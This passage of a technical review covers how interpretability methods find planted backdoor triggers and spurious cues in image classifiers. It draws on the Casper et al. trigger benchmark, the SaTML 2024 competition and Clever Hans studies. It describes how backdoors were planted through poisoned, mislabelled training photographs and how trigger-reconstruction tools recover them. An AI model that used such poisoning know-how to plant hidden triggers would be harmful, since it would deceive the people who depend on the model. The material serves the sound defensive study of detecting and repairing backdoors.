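For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap marked the square more strongly than the animal. The inspector did not need to suspect a square or have a test image with one. This goes beyond the training-point ranking in the 2022 study, which required a test image with the cue and did not show which part of a training image mattered.

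This example favours the method, though. All the sheep in the training set had the square, so the ranking could hardly return a sheep without it, and an inspector who scrolled through the training images would have noticed the square anyway. A subtle blur in the training images would be a harder test. The method also requires access to the training data.

Errors of this kind may also be rare when only some of the training images carry the cue. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, as the share of dog training images with a planted patch rose, the network soon classified ships with the patch as dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it. With a less common cue, an inspector who has only clean test images would see few errors to trace. The inspector could still trace correct predictions, but would not know which of thousands of images to start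 with.

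## Synthesised images that help people find planted triggers

An inspector who has neither the training data nor an image containing the trigger can still synthesise images to look for it. A classifier can score any grid of pixels, not just photographs, so an optimiser that follows the gradient to raise the "goose" score may produce a strawberry trigger even if nobody suggested looking for one.

The search can fail even when drawing a goose is not an easier way to raise the score. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(*s* − 1), where *s* measures how much the image resembles a strawberry. For an image with *s* = 0, the unit's output and gradient are both zero, so the unit gives the optimiser no gradient towards a strawberry. Classifiers also respond strongly to many patterns that mean nothing to people, so the search may produce speckle that raises the score but that people can't interpret.

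Casper and colleagues measured how often synthesised images are useful by planting triggers in a network and asking people to identify them from the images alone.

### Twelve backdoors in one network

The team briefly fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a small fraction of which had a trigger and a wrong label. Some triggers are patches pasted into the photograph. Others are styles, applied by repainting the whole photograph in the texture of another picture. The rest are natural objects already in the photograph.

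| Trigger | Type | Works on photographs of | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | patch | anything | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | patch | anything | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | style | anything | vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | style | anything | ice cream | 100% |
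| Jellybeans | style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | style | ladles | capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | object | anything | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | object | anything | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | object | anything | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | object | anything | spoonbill | 42.8% |

The success rate is the share of validation images with the trigger that receive the wrong label. Triggers that work on only one class imitate failures caused by an unusual combination, such as a strawberry next to a red wolf. All the triggers are easy to see and name, because the benchmark tests tools for human inspectors. Security researchers usually worry more about triggers that people can't see.

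Planting the backdoors lowered accuracy on clean validation photographs by 2.9 percentage points. This is more than 25 times the standard deviation between normally trained ResNet-50s, so the network is not a subtle anomaly in Denain and Steinhardt's sense. But the network contains 16 backdoors, the 12 in the table and four that the team kept secret for a later competition. A network with a single backdoor would probably lose much less accuracy. Part of the loss may also have come from the extra training and from validation photographs that happen to show a fork or an apple.

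### Seven ways to search for a trigger

Casper and colleagues first tested seven methods from earlier research. The team gave every method the target class, such as "goose". If a trigger worked on only one source class, they also gave that class to the methods that paste something into a photograph. A real inspector would know neither class, and would face 1,000 possible targets for a trigger that works on any photograph, or 1,000 × 999 source-target pairs for one that works on a single class. For each trigger, the team generated 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met that method's objective.

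An adversarial patch is the most direct approach. The computer starts from a random patch *p*, pastes it into many photographs *x* at random places and with random distortions *T*, and adjusts its pixels to minimise

average over x and T of error(x with T(p) pasted in, target class) + λ × roughness(p)

The roughness term adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The random placements and distortions rule out patches that work only in one exact position.

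TABOR, which other researchers designed to reconstruct backdoor triggers, also searches for the trigger's shape. It optimises a pattern *p* together with a mask *m*, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and blends them into the photograph:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Penalties on the size and strength of the reconstruction favour a small, compact trigger. TABOR recovered triggers of a few pixels this way but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. For the style triggers, Casper's team relaxed the penalties and used a uniform mask so the pattern could cover the whole image.

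Four of the seven methods are feature visualizations, which don't use a source photograph. Two of these, the Fourier versions, represent the image as a sum of waves and optimise the strength of each wave. The other two optimise the weights of a CPPN, a small auxiliary network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The choice affects which images the optimiser reaches easily. A CPPN tends to produce smooth, connected shapes because neighbouring coordinates usually receive similar colours.

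Each version comes in two forms, one for the output unit of the target class and one for inner units. To choose the inner units, the team ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time in the second-to-last layer, and kept the ten units that raised the target score most on average. In a ResNet-50 the target score is a weighted sum of these activations,

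S = b + Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ

so doubling *a*ⱼ raises *S* by *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ. The procedure therefore selects units that contribute a lot to the score on ordinary photographs. A unit that responds only to a smiley patch will have almost no activation on photographs without one, and the procedure will pass over it even if its weight is large. In this form, feature visualization depends on a dataset after all.

Robust feature-level adversaries, the seventh method, are adversarial patches made with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The computer changes the activations inside the generator, rather than changing pixels directly, until its picture fools the classifier. Because the generator has learned to make pictures of real things, the patches tend to look more like objects than like speckle.

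The team added a second version of this method, which adjusts the generator's weights so that each new list of random numbers yields another adversarial patch. The inspector can then sample many patches quickly and look for what they have in common.

### From a synthetic patch to a photograph of a cat

Even when a synthetic patch is readable, people may not be sure which part of it affects the network. If the patch looks like a striped cat, the network may be responding to the cat, the stripes, or some detail that people don't notice. SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), the team's other new method, replaces the synthetic patch with real photographs that have a similar effect. In one example, the team used it to find that pasting a cat into a picture of a photocopier can make the network label the picture as a printer.

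The search starts with ten synthetic patches that make the classifier label photocopiers as "printers". It records the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer for each patch and for about 265,000 natural pictures, most of them from public image collections. A natural picture whose activations resemble those of a synthetic patch may also have a similar effect on the label.

Some activations matter more than others. If all ten patches activate a unit about equally, the unit probably has something to do with the effect, whereas a unit that only one patch activates may be incidental. With μⱼ and σⱼ for the mean and standard deviation of unit *j* over the ten patches, its weight is

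wⱼ = max(0, 1 − σⱼ/μⱼ)

For example, a unit with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.95, and one whose standard deviation exceeds its mean is excluded. The team also weights each patch by how well it fools the classifier. As printed, this second weighting has almost no effect, because it multiplies all of a patch's activations by the same factor, and the next step compares activations by cosine similarity, which ignores such scaling unless the factor is zero.

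The computer then takes the 300 natural pictures most similar to any of the patches, pastes each into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keeps the ten pictures that most raise the network's confidence in "printer". This takes 15,000 runs of the network, while testing all 265,000 pictures would take about 13 million. Pasting the pictures in also tests their effect directly, so the inspector knows that the cat pictures change the label.

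Before pasting, SNAFUE discards every picture for which the network already ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels. Otherwise it would return pictures of the target class itself, such as printers. On a backdoored network, however, this filter could also discard the trigger. If the network has learned to label photographs of forks "cicada", it will rank "cicada" among the top ten labels for many pictures of forks.

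### Failures that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without planted triggers. Some of the failures it exposed probably come from biases in the training photographs. For instance, a young child in the image makes the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Other failures seem to occur because the network treats things that look alike as equivalent, such as black and white birds and killer whales, or red and orange cars and fiddler crabs. The team knew of nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks, all designed partly by hand, and SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine.

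Such patches were common. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team tried to make the network misclassify photographs as each of the five classes it most often confuses with the correct one. In all but one of these 5,000 pairs, at least one natural picture fooled the network on at least one photograph. Of the 50,000 natural pictures, 6.9% fooled it on at least half of the photographs. As a control, the team pasted in pieces of real target-class photographs, and 10.4% of these fooled the network on at least half.

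Dissimilar classes were harder to confuse. In 100 attempts to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one natural picture in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The team chose these classes because a vehicle that fails to recognise a person is a practical danger.

A patch that changes the label is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, since thousands of such patches work on a normal network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a programme on backdoor detection, notes that methods that reconstruct triggers could likewise recover an attack that works on a clean network, leading the inspector to report a backdoor that isn't there. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion*, criticises earlier methods for a similar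 reason and uses an image generator guided by the classifier to narrow the search.

### What 1,000 people recognised

To compare the methods, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each of the 12 triggers, participants were given eight options and chose the one they thought the images showed. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

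The best single method reached 49%. If people either recognised a trigger or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 42% of cases, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49. SNAFUE, CPPN visualizations of the output unit, and the two versions of robust feature-level adversaries did best on average. TABOR and both Fourier visualizations did not convincingly succeed. The Fourier and CPPN versions optimise the same output unit, so the difference between them must come from how they represent the image.

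The exact ranking of the best methods is uncertain. With 100 people per group, the result for one method on one trigger has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and 12 triggers are a small sample of possible faults. Two of the leading methods are also the team's own. The group that saw all the images did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. The team still recommends combining methods, because it is hard to predict which one will work on a given trigger.

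Images of inner units helped people less than images of the output unit. The team gives two likely reasons. A network may represent a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, so no single unit shows it. Many of the units that contribute to a class are also unrelated to the trigger, so their images are distracting. The team selected inner units using photographs that mostly lack the trigger, which may have made both problems worse. Inner units chosen by another criterion might be more informative.

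The survey was easier than a real inspection because one of the eight options was always correct, so participants never had to decide whether there was a trigger at all. People looking at images from a network with no trigger will also see shapes in them and could pick an option just as confidently. The 49% therefore measures how often people identify a trigger that exists, and the survey provides no false-alarm rate.

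### Styles, the unsolved case

No method was generally successful at helping people identify the style triggers. If people did no better than chance on the four questions about these triggers, a method that averaged 49% overall would have scored about 67% on the other eight, so its low average would mostly be due to the style triggers.

A plausible reason that style triggers are hard to find is that a style is a property of the whole image. An adversarial patch covers only part of a photograph, so it can't reproduce a photograph repainted in jellybeans. Feature visualizations fill the whole image, but they often consist of repeating textures regardless of what the network has learned, so people may not notice that one of these textures is the trigger. A weak planted association can't be the reason, because the elephant-skin trigger works on every image, and even wood grain, the weakest style,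 works on 82%, about twice the rate of the natural objects.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that style triggers remained hard to identify with newer methods too. They suggest that current techniques may be unable to show a style clearly, or that untrained participants may be unable to recognise one. Showing people photographs with the real trigger applied could separate these explanations. If they still failed to choose the right style from eight options, better synthesis would not help them.

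### Machines as readers of the images

Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried CLIP in 2023, a network that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. For each question, CLIP compared the synthesised images with the eight options and split a confidence score among the options. The team concluded that people were better and more consistent than CLIP.

However, the team scored people by how often they answered correctly, and CLIP by its average confidence in the correct answer. If CLIP always gave the correct option 30% and each of the others 10%, it would choose correctly every time but score only 30%. Counting how often CLIP ranked the correct option first would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap.

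In a second trial, the team had one model caption the natural pictures from SNAFUE and asked ChatGPT to summarise what the captions had in common. This worked for cats and children. For red cars the summary mentioned the cars but missed the colour, and for pictures with parallel stripes it reported no common theme.

Today's vision-language models are far more capable than CLIP, but nobody appears to have repeated the survey with them. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which used 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, in place of people in five earlier studies of explanations. None of the five studies used synthesised triggers. In one, healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a classifier's training data. Twelve of the 14 models tended to rank the types of explanation in the same order as people had, but the agreement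 was clearly better than zero for only five models.

A benchmark mainly needs to rank methods correctly, which is easier than scoring them correctly. As Kenny and colleagues point out, a model that underrates all methods by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Two methods stay in the right order as long as the model's errors for them differ by less than the gap between their human scores. A newer model could probably tell the leading methods of 2023 from TABOR, but it might easily rank those leading methods in the wrong order.

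Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 instead of synthesising images from the network's gradients. The agent guesses which attribute a classifier relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and looks at the resulting scores. It then checks its conclusion by generating new images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the scores don't differ as expected. On 130 object recognisers with planted dependencies, the agent did better than versions without this check.

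A language model can easily think of these dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds fully only to birds on a beach. A link between cicadas and forks is much harder to guess. The agent can also retrieve the images in a dataset that score highest for a class, so it might notice forks if the dataset contains them. It would have little chance of discovering that a strawberry patch makes a classifier label a red wolf as a goose. Li and colleagues built the dependencies by combining an object detector with an attribute detector, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify what a network has stored in its weights.

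### The 2024 competition

The 2023 benchmark became the basis of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had six months to beat the 49% record with a new method. They submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known triggers, and the organisers surveyed 100 people per entry as before. A separate challenge was to identify the four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any means.

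Tagade and Rumbelow entered Prototype Generation, a feature visualization method that optimises pixels directly. It places few restrictions on how the image should look, because the restrictions that make other visualizations readable can also produce sensible-looking shapes that the network hasn't learned. Maximising the class score brought out the class's normal features and obscured the triggers. Changing the objective and rewarding variety among the images reduced this problem but did not remove it.

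FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, first optimises a patch, penalising resemblance to the target class. CLIP-based software then describes the patch in words, and an image generator redraws it to match the description. The final images look the most realistic of all the entries, but mistakes in the description can carry over into them. Captions in Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) correctly mention a fork and doughnuts for two of the triggers, but the caption for the apple trigger describes someone holding "a blue and green object".

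Nicolson's TextCAVs produces words instead of images. It is a form of concept activation that needs no example pictures of the concept. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear map *h* from CLIP's activations to those of the classifier under inspection. The text "carrot" then gives the direction

v = h(CLIP("carrot"))

in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Since the score of class *k* is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, its sensitivity to carrots is simply *w*ₖ · *v*, where *w*ₖ is the list of weights for the class. Once *h* is ready, testing another word takes almost no time, so the inspector can rank thousands of words for each class. But the trigger has to be on the list, and for the competition the list came from a language model that had named things similar to the ImageNet classes.

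RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, builds on the 2023 method that adjusts an image generator's weights. It adds a penalty for patches that resemble the target class and selects the most effective patches from several training runs.

Yun and colleagues' entry set the new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, gives no percentage for the record, and the competition report shows it only as bars in a chart. The record must be above 49%, the score entrants had to beat. No entry beat another on every trigger.

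### The secret triggers and the use of a clean network

For the secret triggers, entrants knew the target class but had no list of options to choose from. Five entries submitted guesses, including one by Nguyen that used SNAFUE:

| Secret trigger | Wrong label | Success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24.2% | spoon | spoon | spoon | spoon | wooden spoon |
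| Carrot | drum | 32.2% | barrel | carrot | basket | carrot | carrot |
| Chair | coho salmon | 17.6% | white dog | chair | chair | chair | chair |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40.0% | boxing gloves | Christmas tree | potted plant | potted plant | flowerpot |

TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 identified all four triggers. This is more impressive than a high score in the survey because the entrants had to name the triggers themselves. But they were specialists who could study the network for months, so the result shows what a determined expert can do with these methods and is weaker evidence of what the general public could do.

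Some of the wrong guesses are related to the target class. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag. In these cases SNAFUE seems to have found normal features of the target class instead of the trigger, the same problem Tagade and Rumbelow describe. SNAFUE's filter removes only pictures that the network itself associates with the target class, and it may have removed carrots and potted plants for that reason.

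Both entries with four correct answers compare the suspect network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranks each word by the difference between the two networks' sensitivities to it. "Boxing glove" should raise the score for "punching bag" in both networks, so the difference is small, while "potted plant" should stand out because only the backdoored network links it to punching bags. RFLA-Gen2 compares the two networks' predictions, since a backdoor can make a network confuse its target class with classes that resemble the trigger.

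The comparison was unusually convenient here because the organisers had made the backdoored network by briefly fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50, and clean ResNet-50s are freely available. If the clean network was the one they started from, nearly all the differences came from planting the backdoors. An inspector comparing separately trained networks would need several clean ones to allow for harmless differences, as in Denain and Steinhardt's test.

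TextCAVs has since shown a similar contrast on medical images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays after removing every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. This made support devices a spurious cue for a collapsed lung. The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how sensitive the classifier was to each one. For "collapsed lung", 44 of the top 50 sentences referred to support devices, compared with 13 of 50 for a classifier trained on the full data.

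The cue appeared in the reports, so the inspector did not need to suspect it in advance. But a comparison is still useful, because an inspector who saw only the 13 sentences for the normal classifier might wrongly conclude that somebody had tampered with the network. The inspector might instead infer, correctly, that the full data contain a weaker form of the same bias.

### Are planted triggers too easy to find?

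Training on mislabelled images with a consistent trigger tends to make a classifier strongly associate the trigger with the assigned label, so Casper and colleagues concede that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults. A real fault may depend on several features at once, or raise the probability of a mistake only slightly. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* says that although not all real bugs resemble backdoors, the benchmark can still serve as "a basic sanity check".

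This defence holds when a method fails. If a method can't expose a strong, simple association with a nameable object, we should expect it to do worse on weaker ones, so the failures of TABOR and Fourier visualization count against them. A success shows only that a method can work under favourable conditions. That still matters because, before such benchmarks, many researchers judged their methods by whether the images looked convincing.

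The objection is less damaging because the methods also found the weakest trigger, the chair, which changes the label in only 17.6% of cases. Every entry except SNAFUE found it, while fewer found the potted plant, which works more than twice as often. This may be partly because the success rate is a poor measure of how strongly the network has learned a trigger. A chair may be small or half hidden in many photographs, so the label often stays the same even if the network responds strongly to a chair in full view.

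The strength of the association thus seems to matter less than whether an image or a word can express the trigger. Multiple methods have now helped people find every patch and natural object in the benchmark, according to Casper and colleagues' competition report, but much stronger style triggers remain hidden. An inspector therefore has some reason to trust synthesis for faults that involve recognisable objects, if the target class is known, but little reason to trust it for faults that involve textures, lighting or image quality, which are also common sources of spurious cues.

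Later researchers have also used this kind of backdoor to test whether a fault can be removed without finding it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a ResNet-50 with four patch triggers and four natural-object triggers, planted as in the 2023 benchmark. The repair method trains the network further while disturbing its inner activations in the most harmful way it can find. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this improved the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy by 68% for patches but by only 1.5% for natural objects.

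## Anomalies found in classifiers that nobody had altered

Someone inspecting an ordinary classifier doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find, whereas researchers running a planted test know the fault in advance. The evidence from inspecting ordinary classifiers is mostly individual discoveries, in which someone noticed an odd picture, traced it to a cue, and in the better cases changed the input to check that the classifier used that cue.

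Most of these classifiers are not anomalous in Denain and Steinhardt's sense, because reference networks trained on the same data would probably share their faults. The inspector therefore has to see from the visualizations that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from its questioner. The paper compares two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Both recognised horses in the test photographs very accurately.

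The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class score among the pixels. The computer starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance Rⱼ, unit *i* in the layer below receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to the activation of unit *j*, and *k* runs over all units in the lower layer. For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances of all pixels add up to the score.

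The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on photographs of horses. The test photographs had them too, so the tags improved the classifier's accuracy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

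### Sorting heatmaps into groups

An inspector who looks at a few heatmaps can easily miss a cue like this. If it affects 1 in 50 photographs of a class, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them 67% of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all of a class's heatmaps into groups so that the inspector can look at a few from each.

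The computer makes an LRP heatmap for every photograph, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and calculates how similar each pair is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a common formula for the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity between two heatmaps equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by σ. The same study tried SpRAy on handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zeros formed two groups, one where the classifier recognised the digit by colour and one where it recognised the digit by shape.

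SpRAy calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities to estimate how many groups there are. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no similarity between one group and another, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the inspector looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. A large eigengap suggests that the classifier recognises the class in several distinct ways.

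SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape. The tag probably formed two groups because the heatmaps have to be the same shape, which puts the tag in a different place for each orientation. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it could miss a tag that appeared somewhere different in every photograph, because the bright spots would rarely overlap and might not form a group.

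SpRAy's more impressive result was finding a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The team had already looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. A large eigengap for "aeroplane" led them to it, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

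*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets. It uses the eigengap to rank classes, so an inspector can begin with the most suspicious ones, and draws the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map. The inspector's choices still affect what becomes visible. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the horse analysis with newer tools, recommends looking at several kinds of map and grouping because some are more informative than others for a given problem. A group only suggests a problem, since a class may contain two kinds of photograph that a sound classifier treats differently, such as aeroplanes on the ground and in the air.

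### Would any network's heatmap have highlighted the tag?

A bright tag in a heatmap is weak evidence by itself. *Feature salience* reports a test of this in which researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a spurious cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks.

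The networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The other networks showed no comparable drop.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. The researchers used five attribution methods, including two forms of LRP with the settings from the horse study. On watermarked images, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been a spurious cue in training or had appeared equally on both animals explained only 2% to 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave the watermark's area the most importance.

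The evidence in the horse case is stronger than this result might suggest. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, so a tag in the corner doesn't automatically dominate an LRP heatmap. The comparison is imperfect because LRP needs different rules for a Fisher vector classifier. The team used the heatmap to choose which edit to try, but the edited photographs would be convincing without it.

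### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Heatmaps can also help explain a failure that another test has revealed. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In the public training data, the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so any difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. The networks' AUROC was about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals.

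The drop shows that the networks had learned something that didn't carry over, but it doesn't identify the cause. Attribution maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the image borders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays look like positive ones also altered these markers. Swapping the markers between X-rays changed a network's output.

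In this case, anyone with X-rays from a second hospital could have found the problem by measuring accuracy on them. Heatmaps would be more useful to a developer without outside data, but that developer would also find them harder to interpret, because in controlled tests with hospital tags, a sound network's heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as strongly as a faulty network's.

### Searching a network's features for spurious cues

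Another approach is to look through a network's learned features for ones unrelated to the class. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for a ResNet-50 in *Salient ImageNet*. For each class they examined, they selected the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. They showed crowd workers the photographs that activated each unit most, with heatmaps of the regions responsible, and asked whether the unit responded to the object or to something else. For example, a unit selected for a class of sea animal might respond to water.

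They then added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much the accuracy of various networks fell. This check is useful because it doesn't assume that a network uses every feature that people can see in it. But the search covers only five units per class, so it may miss a cue that rarely contributes to the score.

A single unit may also respond to several things at once. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for combinations of units. They collected each unit's contribution wⱼaⱼ to the class score (its weight times its activation) for all training images of the class and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. The score then becomes

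S(x) = average score + Σₗ αₗ(x)

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of direction *l* for image *x*. The researchers looked at the images with the largest contribution in each direction and labelled the directions that showed something other than the object. For "freight car", one direction responded to graffiti, and for "hummingbird", one responded to bird feeders.

Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if the network predicts the class when only the cue is present. They collected test photographs that show the cue without the object, such as graffiti on a wall. The cue is common in ImageNet, but the failure appears only in photographs like these, which the validation set largely lacks. Because the photographs are unedited, they are closer to what a classifier would encounter in use than photographs with a tag pasted on.

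Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive:

S_fixed(x) = S(x) − max(αₗ(x), 0)

The network needs no further training, but the repair only works for cues that somebody has already found. It may also lower the score for real freight cars with graffiti.

### Graffiti inside a vision transformer

More recent work applies this idea to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches, usually 196 of them, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer computes something from the tokens and adds the result to them. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which describes each token *x* with a few features from a large dictionary:

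z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to *x*. People then look at the images that activate each feature most and name the feature, for example "wheel".

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) connects such features across layers to form a circuit, a graph of the features that led to a prediction. The strength of the link from feature *u* to a later feature *d* is

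I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where *m* is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and *u*′ is the median activation of *u*. This estimates how much *m* would fall if *u* dropped to its usual level and affected the output only through *d*.

For a photograph of a freight car, the circuit showed that the feature for "freight car" depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers examined seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already linked to spurious cues, using one photograph with the cue for each, and found a corresponding feature every time. They then switched off that feature and measured how well the network separated photographs of the object from photographs of the cue alone:

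| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUROC, object against cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature switched off per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Switching off one feature achieved about 80% of SpuFix's improvement without analysing the whole training set. This is good evidence that the features matter and that the repair works on photographs other than the one used to find it. As a control, switching off the wheel feature instead would help show whether the improvement is specific to graffiti.

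It is weaker evidence that the circuits can reveal a fault nobody knows about, because the team knew which cue to expect and chose a photograph that contained it. An inspector who didn't know this would see containers, wheels and graffiti and have to decide which of them is a mistake. That is easy for graffiti, but much harder in a medical image, where the inspector may not know which signs are relevant.

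### Flagging cues without human labels

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate this decision. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the computations of a transformer's layers. A transcoder's weights are fixed after training, so the researchers can calculate how strongly feature *s* is connected to a later feature *t* without choosing a photograph:

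w(s → t) = ( Σₗ D_{s,l} ) · E_t

Here D_{s,l} is the pattern that *s* adds to layer *l*, and E_t is the pattern to which *t* responds. Two features may have a strong connection even though they never occur in the same image, so the final weight is

ŵ(s → t) = (share of cases in which both are active) × w(s → t)

To check that these weights matter, the team replaced the activations of the ten features most strongly connected to a class with their averages. Across 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 44% for an ordinary transformer and from 60% to 22% for CLIP. Replacing random features had little effect.

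A feature with a strong connection to a class counts as spurious if it is rarely active in photographs of that class, and as causal if it is often active. The photographs come from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the influence of any single dataset's bias. Chen and colleagues present two examples from a transformer trained on ImageNet, graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match what Neuhaus and colleagues found three years earlier. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging, but the examples don't show whether the newer method can discover an unknown cue, or how often it raises a false alarm in the other 998 classes.

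The rule will sometimes misclassify features. If nearly every photograph of a bird shows blue sky, the sky feature will be strong and often active, so the method will classify it as causal. The additional collections help only if they contain many birds against other backgrounds. The method could also classify a genuine but rare sign, such as an animal's underside, as spurious. It flags features automatically, but people must still name them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

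They also tried to remove a known cue, the background in the Waterbirds dataset, where most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. They compared the circuits for the two backgrounds and switched off the features that appeared in only one. For a classifier based on CLIP, accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached only 53% on the waterbirds.

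The results for these two groups don't show whether the repair removed the effect of the background or just made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often. Testing landbirds in front of water would help distinguish the two, because a general shift towards "waterbird" would probably reduce accuracy most on those images. The procedure also requires the user to know that the background is the problem.

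### Removing parts of the image

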